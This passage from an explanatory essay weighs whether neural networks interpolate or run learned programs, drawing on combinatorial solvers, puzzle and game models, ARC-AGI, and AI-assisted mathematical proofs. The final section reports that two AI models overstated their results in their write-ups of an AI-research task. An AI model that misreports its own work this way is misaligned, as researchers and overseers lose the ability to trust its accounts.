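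A simple greedy method picks a node with the fewest remaining edges, deletes it and its neighbours, and repeats. On the path, it starts at one end and finds all three guests. A cruder version that picks nodes at random might start with B, which rules out A and C, and would then finish with two.

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, used a network in which each node repeatedly updates a list of numbers from its neighbours' lists. Each node $i$ ends with a value $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and training reduces

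$$-\sum_i p_i + P\sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} p_i\,p_j$$

The first term rewards including nodes, and the second penalises including both ends of an edge. With $P=2$, choosing A, C and E gives −3, while choosing every node gives 3. At the end, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1. Schuetz and colleagues reported that the method matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of variables.

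Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber had compared their graph neural network with only one other method for finding independent sets, and that method was slow. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran a greedy method on the same kind of random graph. When every node had five neighbours, the greedy method found sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, answered that greedy methods naturally do well on graphs with few edges, and that their networks could beat greedy methods on denser colouring problems.

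The dispute has little bearing on how networks generalise, because this method trains a new network for every graph. Gradient descent is the search method, and there are no training examples to interpolate between.

### Networks trained on thousands of graphs

In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) tested methods that do learn from examples. They trained each method on 4,000 random graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same size and density, which should suit a learned method. The table shows the average size of the sets each method found.

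| Method | 1,000 nodes, 30 neighbours on average | 1,000 nodes, 100 neighbours | 3,000 nodes, 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 151.0 | 60.6 | 451.9 |
| KaMIS (classical solver) | 163.8 | 66.6 | 493.1 |
| LwD (learned) | 158.4 | 63.9 | 473.3 |
| LTFT (learned) | 150.0 | 60.9 | 449.0 |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 143.8 | 55.4 | 413.4 |

KaMIS chooses nodes greedily, simplifies the graph, and uses local search, which can remove nodes it chose earlier. It beat every learned method here, even though it ran on a single processor thread. The best of them, LwD, came within about 4%.

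LwD can't have got that close by copying the answers to similar graphs. Two random graphs with 1,000 nodes and 30 neighbours per node share only about 3% of their edges, so no graph in the training set closely resembles a new one. The networks must rely on local patterns that recur in every graph, much as small diffusion models build new pictures from patches seen in training.

Wu and colleagues could identify what one network, LTFT, had learned. LTFT adds one node at a time and never removes any. On most graphs with at least 30 neighbours per node, it picked a node with the fewest remaining edges in more than 85% of rounds. Training had thus found something close to a short, reusable program, as the program view predicts, but that program was the greedy method, which a programmer can write in a few lines. When Wu and colleagues put the best solvers' choices in a comparable order, the choices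 differed from the greedy rule mainly in the first third. Better methods seem to gain their advantage from these early choices.

Learned methods do much worse when test problems differ from the training problems. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun et al., 2025) collects problems from competitions and public archives, including delivery routes, factory schedules and tours of up to ten million cities. On a standard benchmark, one network had found tours within 0.72% of the best known length. Its gap was 10% on FrontierCO's easier tours and 77% on its hard ones. FrontierCO counts a run with no valid answer as a 100% gap, so the 77% may partly reflect runs that ran out of memory or time. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe et al., 2025) draws training and test problems from one fixed map of locations. The networks' disadvantage against classical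 solvers shrank, as one would expect if networks depend on familiar structure.

The results are similar for logic formulas. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with Focused Metropolis Search, a classical method that repeatedly picks a random variable in a random unsatisfied clause. It flips the variable if that reduces the number of unsatisfied clauses, and occasionally even if it doesn't. With three variables per clause, the better network solved 92% of the formulas known to be satisfiable and the classical method nearly 100%. With four, the figures were 67% and 95%. A longer run of the classical method had identified most of the satisfiable formulas, which may inflate its score slightly. The networks had trained on formulas with up to 256 variables and became less reliable at 1,024,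 while the classical methods stayed reliable.

### The overlap gap property

A network that interpolates smoothly should give similar answers to similar inputs. For some random problems, mathematicians have proved that methods with this property can't reliably find near-optimal solutions. The proofs use the *overlap gap property*, which means any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance.

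Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, gives the example of a very large club in which half of all pairs of members know each other. The task is to find the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. With $N$ members in the club and $L=\log_2 N$, the largest such group has about $2L$ members, but the best known fast method finds only about $L$. By Gamarnik's formula, two such groups of size $1.9L$ share either at most about $0.21L$ members or at least about $1.79L$.

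Now suppose a method is *stable*, meaning that changing one friendship changes its answer by only a few people. We run it on the club, redraw one pair's friendship by tossing a coin, run it again, and continue until we have redrawn every pair. The final club is unrelated to the first, so its large groups share few members with the method's first answer. If the method always found a group of size $1.9L$, its answers would move gradually from complete overlap with the first answer to almost none, so at some stage the overlap would be near $L$. But a version of the property that covers the whole series of clubs rules out such an overlap at every stage, so the method must fail at some stage. In general, the argument works whenever the gap is wider than the most the method's answer can change in one step.

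Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, applied this to the dispute over independent sets. In a graph network with $R$ rounds of updates, each node's decision depends only on the part of the graph within $R$ steps of it. If $R$ stays fixed while the graph grows, the network finds an independent set at most about half the size of the largest one on random graphs where every node has the same, very large number of neighbours. A simple greedy method already achieves half. Schuetz and colleagues, in their reply to another critic, Stefan Boettcher (2023), complained that critics had treated the plainest kind of graph network as if it represented them all. The theorem largely answers this complaint, because it holds however the network computes its updates.

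Several kinds of method escape:

- The theorem no longer applies to networks whose number of rounds grows with the problem, like those that Skenderi and colleagues tested. They still lost to classical methods, but for some other reason.
- Gaussian elimination solves systems of parity equations that have the overlap gap property. Its answer can change completely when one equation changes.
- Standard algorithms find shortest paths quickly, although Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, proved that this problem has the property too. In a random network, two nearly shortest routes are either the same or share hardly any links.
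- Online algorithms deal with nodes one at a time and may be unstable. According to *Algorithmic Phase Transition for Large Independent Sets in Dense Hypergraphs* (2026), they are the only fast methods known to succeed on dense random graphs, and researchers have needed separate arguments to prove limits on them.

Li and Schramm also warn that many of these proofs rule out only algorithms that succeed almost every time, so a fairly stable method may still work on most inputs. For some problems, later work also ruled out stable algorithms that succeed less often. Stable methods also face obstacles other than the overlap gap property. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves a similar limit without using that property.

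These theorems describe precisely how a smooth map from problems to solutions can fail. But they apply equally to many classical algorithms, so the weakness isn't specific to networks. They also concern enormous graphs. On graphs with up to a million nodes, KaMIS found independent sets more than 20% larger than the supposed limit for fast methods. Wu and colleagues note that a proof behind this limit assumes an average of more than $e^{20}$ neighbours per node, or about 485 million. The overlap gap is therefore unlikely to explain why learned methods lose on graphs of ordinary size.

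### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails on easy ones

The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four frame. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order, with the empty square in the bottom-right corner.

Half of all arrangements of the 15-puzzle are impossible to solve. Each move swaps the empty square with a tile. If we colour the frame like a chessboard, each move also takes the empty square to the opposite colour, so if it starts and finishes in the same corner, the number of moves, and therefore of swaps, must be even. An ordered board with only 14 and 15 exchanged needs an odd number of swaps, so no sequence of moves can solve it. By the same parity rule, exchanging any two tiles makes a solvable board unsolvable. This leaves 16!/2, or about ten trillion, solvable boards.

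Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a conventional algorithm's solutions to a million random solvable boards of the 15-puzzle. The language had 17 symbols, for the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. Each training text gave the starting board in 16 symbols, then listed the tile moved at each step, and ended with a full stop once the board was in order.

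The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. Training had covered about one in ten million of the possible boards, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

But it failed on a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It did the same on a board already solved, where it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

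Bhatia explains that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels where training boards were plentiful, but fell sharply on easier boards, which were rare in training. This fits Chollet's prediction that familiarity matters more than difficulty.

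The failure is more informative because every training solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the training data contained a million correct last moves. But those moves almost always came after a long series of others, and the board written out at the start was almost never nearly solved. A program that worked out the current board and chose a move from it would make the same move however the board had arisen, so the model must have learned something narrower. It was still general enough to solve boards that were not in the training data, which is hard to explain by dense sampling.

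General-purpose language models have also struggled with sliding-tile puzzles. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four of them, including GPT-5-Thinking, on the three-by-three version without letting them run code. The models often made invalid moves and planned poorly.

### Chess with and without search

A chess program usually combines an evaluation, which estimates how good a position is, with a search, which tries out moves and replies and evaluates the resulting positions. With about 30 legal moves per position, looking four moves ahead gives roughly 800,000 lines of play. Most strong programs now combine a network for the evaluation with search, so their results don't show how much the network could do alone.

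*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a neural network that plays chess without searching through future moves. The researchers took positions from ten million human games, had the chess program Stockfish judge the possible moves, and trained a Transformer with 270 million weights to predict those judgements. The Transformer then played whichever move it rated highest. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Chess has far too many positions for any training set to cover densely, so playing this well requires considerable generalisation.

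Search still helped. In a tournament between programs, the Transformer scored 2299. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned by playing itself, scored 1853 when it used only its network's evaluations and 2502 with a modest search. A gap that large means the version with search would take about 98% of the points against the version without it. The Transformer also sometimes made aimless moves in winning positions, since it rated many moves equally good and did not follow a plan for finishing the game. And its training data came from Stockfish's searches, so it had learned to imitate the results of search.

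A network may also do some searching internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions where the best line was a move, a reply and a second move, they altered the network's internal state one square at a time. Altering it at the square where the second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. A simple probe of the internal state could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network looks a short way ahead, at least in tactical positions, which the researchers selected because a weaker network got them wrong. A network that only recalled the values of similar positions would seem to have no need to represent a particular future move.

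### An amateur strategy against superhuman Go programs

Go programs have long beaten the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it loses to human amateurs.

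The attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used this strategy to beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

More search made the attack less effective, but the attack still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The search uses the evaluation to choose which lines to explore, so it can overlook the moves that would save the ring.

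In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained the program on hand-made positions containing such rings, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its convolutional network with a Transformer. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. The second result is the most informative, because the training supplied many more examples of the problem and the program still did not learn a general rule for judging such groups. An ordinary program can judge whether a ring is in danger by following the connected stones and counting the empty points next to them. Like the 15-puzzle model, KataGo was extremely reliable on positions that arise in normal play but badly misjudged some others.

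### Programs that propose, programs that check

Many combinatorial problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, so a system can safely use an unreliable network by having it make many proposals and keeping only those that pass the check. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies this idea to programs. A language model writes a short function, an ordinary computer runs it and scores the result, and the best functions go into the next prompt as examples to improve on.

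FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A deck whose cards vary in eight features, each with three possible values, has 6,561 different cards. The task is to collect as many cards as possible without including any three that, on every feature, are either all the same or all different. The largest collection previously known had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote a function that gives each card a priority, rather than listing the cards itself, and a greedy procedure added cards in that order whenever the rules allowed.

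AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses stronger language models than FunSearch and can edit whole programs. It needed thousands of proposals for a problem, compared with about a million for FunSearch. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. It also found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous best.

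Later systems have tried to make better use of each attempt. ShinkaEvolve, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2025, improved on an AlphaEvolve circle-packing result using about 150 proposals. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) updates the language model's weights while the model works on a single problem, so that it learns from its own attempts.

The results are less consistent on practical problems. Feng and colleagues included FunSearch and two similar systems in their benchmark. The programs these systems wrote sometimes beat the best classical solvers, which the purely neural methods rarely did, but the programs' quality varied greatly from problem to problem. Feng and colleagues think this is because the language models can't reliably select the algorithms that will work well from those they have learned.

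These systems need much less from the network than the direct methods do. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, the checker finds it, and the other 999 waste only computing time. Each useful proposal may well be a variation on code from the training data, as Chollet's account would suggest. But the finished function is an ordinary program, which applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the search can combine many small variations into something not found in any training example. Since Chollet exempts systems that search, their successes aren't evidence against his view.

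## Reasoning models on unfamiliar puzzles and open mathematics

Chollet exempts systems that search from his claims about fixed networks, and that exemption now covers many of the models people use. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It has usually been trained with reinforcement learning that rewards chains leading to correct answers. While writing, it can try an idea, detect a mistake and start again. Its results bear more on whether a system built around a fixed network can solve kinds of problems that its training did not cover than on Chollet's claims about the network itself.

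### A test with a new rule every time

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that the largest shape turns red. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

A network that interpolates should fail on these tasks. A few examples can't densely sample a task's possible inputs, and examples from other tasks don't help much because each task has its own rule. Solving the tasks requires only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, so a model also gains little from training on a lot of text.

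The early results fitted this expectation. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks with a brute-force search over programs. Language models grew enormously in the following years, but those that answered directly still did poorly. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% by training a network further on each task's own examples. That December, Chollet reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. (This version of o3 had trained on ARC's public practice tasks.)

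Chollet explains the change by distinguishing a fixed model from one that adapts while it works. The contestants' networks adapted by changing their weights. o3's weights stayed fixed, but its chain of thought let it try a rule on the examples and revise it, in effect building a procedure for the task.

The failure of models without this ability supports his claim about fixed networks and counts against the strongest version of the program view. If ordinary training had given these models reusable procedures and the ability to combine them, they should have been able to recolour the largest shape. But o3 is also a fixed network, one that reads its own earlier output, so the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. As with parity, writing out intermediate steps greatly changes what such a network can do.

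Later models did well on ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes part of this progress to dense sampling. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by ARC's numbers, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its numbering. This is good evidence that the model's training set included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the score those data explain.

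### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 picture in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. As a practical test of novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

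The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and the test stops a model at five times the human number, which would earn 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that beat just the first level of every game at human speed would score about 7%.

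The foundation gives the human result as 100% because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not mean that a typical person can finish them all. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

In recordings of their games, those two models often noticed what a key did without working out how that helped them win. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which depended on what a click actually did.

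Chollet's account predicts this, since the models retrieved the nearest familiar game and acted on it. A defender of the program view has to say that the models had many procedures but could not tell which one fitted. The convex hull doesn't help decide between the two views, because nearly every picture of this size lies outside it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model selects what to write in its visible notes, which carry over to the next turn. In the Provider Adapter set-up, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the system condenses the record when it gets too long.

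| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

When Astra kept its record, the amount of reasoning per turn made almost no difference. This suggests that it lost points in the Standard set-up mostly because it lost information, not because the games were too unfamiliar. Its score of 62.7% in that set-up is still far above GPT-5.5's 0.43% in the same set-up.

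With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so the comparison leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models learned to win. (People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, against roughly $13 for a person's attempt.)

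Astra's notes look like a small programming language. In a game with extending arms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes recorded its position, the direction it faced, or the coordinates of each control. In a separate test, researchers let Astra run code. It wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving guards, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

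Astra's notes in the Standard set-up are good evidence that it worked out explicit rules for each game and planned with them. A model's description of its own method can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of addition was, but Astra needs the information in these notes for its next turn, so they are part of the computation. The program view predicts that a model will work out rules and plan with them, although here the program is in the notes and not in the weights.

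The result is harder to reconcile with the position that Chollet's foundation took in April 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and can check their answers exactly. It says they still depend on task-specific training, which now covers chains of reasoning as well as answers. The games seemed to meet neither condition, since they were new and came with no instructions.

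Astra may have trained on many similar games. The foundation had warned of this, and the scores alone can't rule it out. But the private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on similar games would help only if it taught the model how to learn a new game, as practice on many grammars did for Lake and Baroni's network. A defender of the interpolation view could call this interpolation between games, but it is a much broader ability than blending stored answers.

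In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A year earlier, many people had taken an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), as proof that reasoning models don't reason. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

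Every model got worse as the puzzles grew and eventually scored near zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at around eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

Compounding errors could explain the collapse. A model that got each move right 99.7% of the time and never corrected a mistake would solve five disks about 91% of the time, eight disks 46% and ten disks 5%. The method in the prompt didn't help, perhaps because the models already knew it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

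Other results from the study do fit Chollet's view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. It failed even with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Familiarity can explain this difference between the puzzles, which a fixed error rate per move can't.

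Critics objected that the models had run out of output space. One critic quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that no model could print the full solution for more than 13 disks. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full solution is 255 moves and takes only a few thousand tokens.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models did very well on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves. Many readers took the paper seriously, but Alex Lawsen wrote it as satire, according to a correction in Shin (2025), a journal-club post also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, like the Apple study. Even if the result holds, both views predict it, because the program is short and also appears in many textbooks.

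Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the limit on output length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting from the current position. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks, so output length was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth.

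Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but those puzzles have no solution. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The larger puzzle can be easier because a boat for four lets the pairs stay together, so the restrictions never matter. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but the solver only has to repeat one short rule. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and the solver has to search. We would expect a model that can repeat a rule to succeed with 100 pairs, and its success shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

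*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 could solve the Tower of Hanoi only up to roughly seven or eight disks. But the voting system that made just over a million moves without an error solved the same puzzle with 20 disks. The eight-disk limit therefore reflects how reliably those models worked alone, and is little evidence about whether a language model can follow the procedure.

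### Hundreds of open problems at once

Open problems in mathematics, unlike puzzles, have no known solutions that could be in the training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 such problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems posed at about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. For another 27%, the model solved special cases. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

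The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of width one, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width along the edge, but OpenAI's model excluded them from the outer eighth on each side. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x=10^{24}$, the two limits are about $10^{21}$ and $10^{12}$.

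Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a Lean version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little space one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A proof for every dimension needs a general argument, so the models can't have produced it by averaging over known cases.

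### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and an attempt to write it out in prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop".

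The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that its theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the steps.

As in other systems that propose and check, Claude didn't have to be reliable by itself, because Lean rejects every faulty step and the model can try again. Without that check, a model that made one error per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines.

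Alpöge also contributed a great deal. By his account, as summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage, says he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in directing the model and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but he supposes both contributed.

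### Do the proofs recombine known techniques?

To a large extent, they seem to. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), gives the most specific testimony. His favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field, ergodic theory. He found this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative".

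The zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One mathematician quoted by Leech and colleagues saw "nothing much" original in it. The result astonished others. Tim Santens had thought of it as "complete science fiction", and Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. These reactions are consistent, since a proof can be surprising even if each method it uses is familiar.

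It is too early to say for the Riemann hypothesis itself. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. OpenAI's proofs are also hard to trace to their sources. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note in *oai-math-revised* that the write-ups can be hard to follow and have incomplete citations, and they have started a project to improve them.

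At least one proof, for Hilbert's tenth problem over fractions, seems to avoid the usual route. The problem asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't use such a definition, and relies on two other new results from the same release.

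On Chollet's account, the models should be bad at combining stored procedures, so recombination doesn't support the claim that they only interpolate, although it is sometimes offered as evidence for it. If a proof needs ten techniques in the right order, with 1,000 to choose from at each step, there are $10^{30}$ possible sequences, and published proofs cover almost none of them. Blending two correct proofs also won't generally give a third, because one wrong step makes a proof invalid.

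The program view predicts that models will combine known parts in new ways, and mathematicians mostly do the same. Sauer's comment began with the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

The results are easier to reconcile with the foundation's position of April 2026. Mathematics meets both conditions in that position, since models have been trained on most of the literature and Lean gives exact feedback. But the foundation also held that "paradigm-shifting innovation" was well out of reach for machines. Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as such innovation depends on whether it contains new ideas that other mathematicians can use.

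The failures could also help test whether the model mainly recombines existing techniques. If it does, it should have solved the problems that needed only those techniques and failed on the rest. Nobody can check this yet, because we don't know what the unsolved problems require.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Reasoning models can be less reliable on simple questions than a proof of the local smoothing conjecture would suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

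Chollet's account predicts mistakes on small variations of a question that don't change its logic. But a model that is right 97% of the time would get all five of five independent tries right only 86% of the time, even if the wording never changed. Mistakes on variations can therefore come from random error as well as from dependence on familiar wording. Separating the two causes requires comparing repeats of the same question with variants of it.

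Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. This fits the distinction between a fixed model and one that adapts while it works. A chain of thought can correct an error in logic, but if the network has misread the picture, it will often reason correctly from the wrong facts. The program view does not specifically explain why failures concentrate in perception. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can fail.

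### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested invention more directly by asking two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

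Of these results, this one best fits Chollet's view of what remains difficult. The models had learned the literature on training networks and should have been able to combine familiar ideas, but they didn't find the idea that mattered. This is evidence against a simple version of the program view, in which a model with the parts should be able to assemble them.

However, the feedback was harder for the models to use than in mathematics. Lean can check immediately whether a step is valid, but an experiment on a training method is slow and noisy, and it rarely shows which idea to try next. The test also involved a single invention, which most human researchers had not come up with either. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show whether models have become better at inventing such a method.
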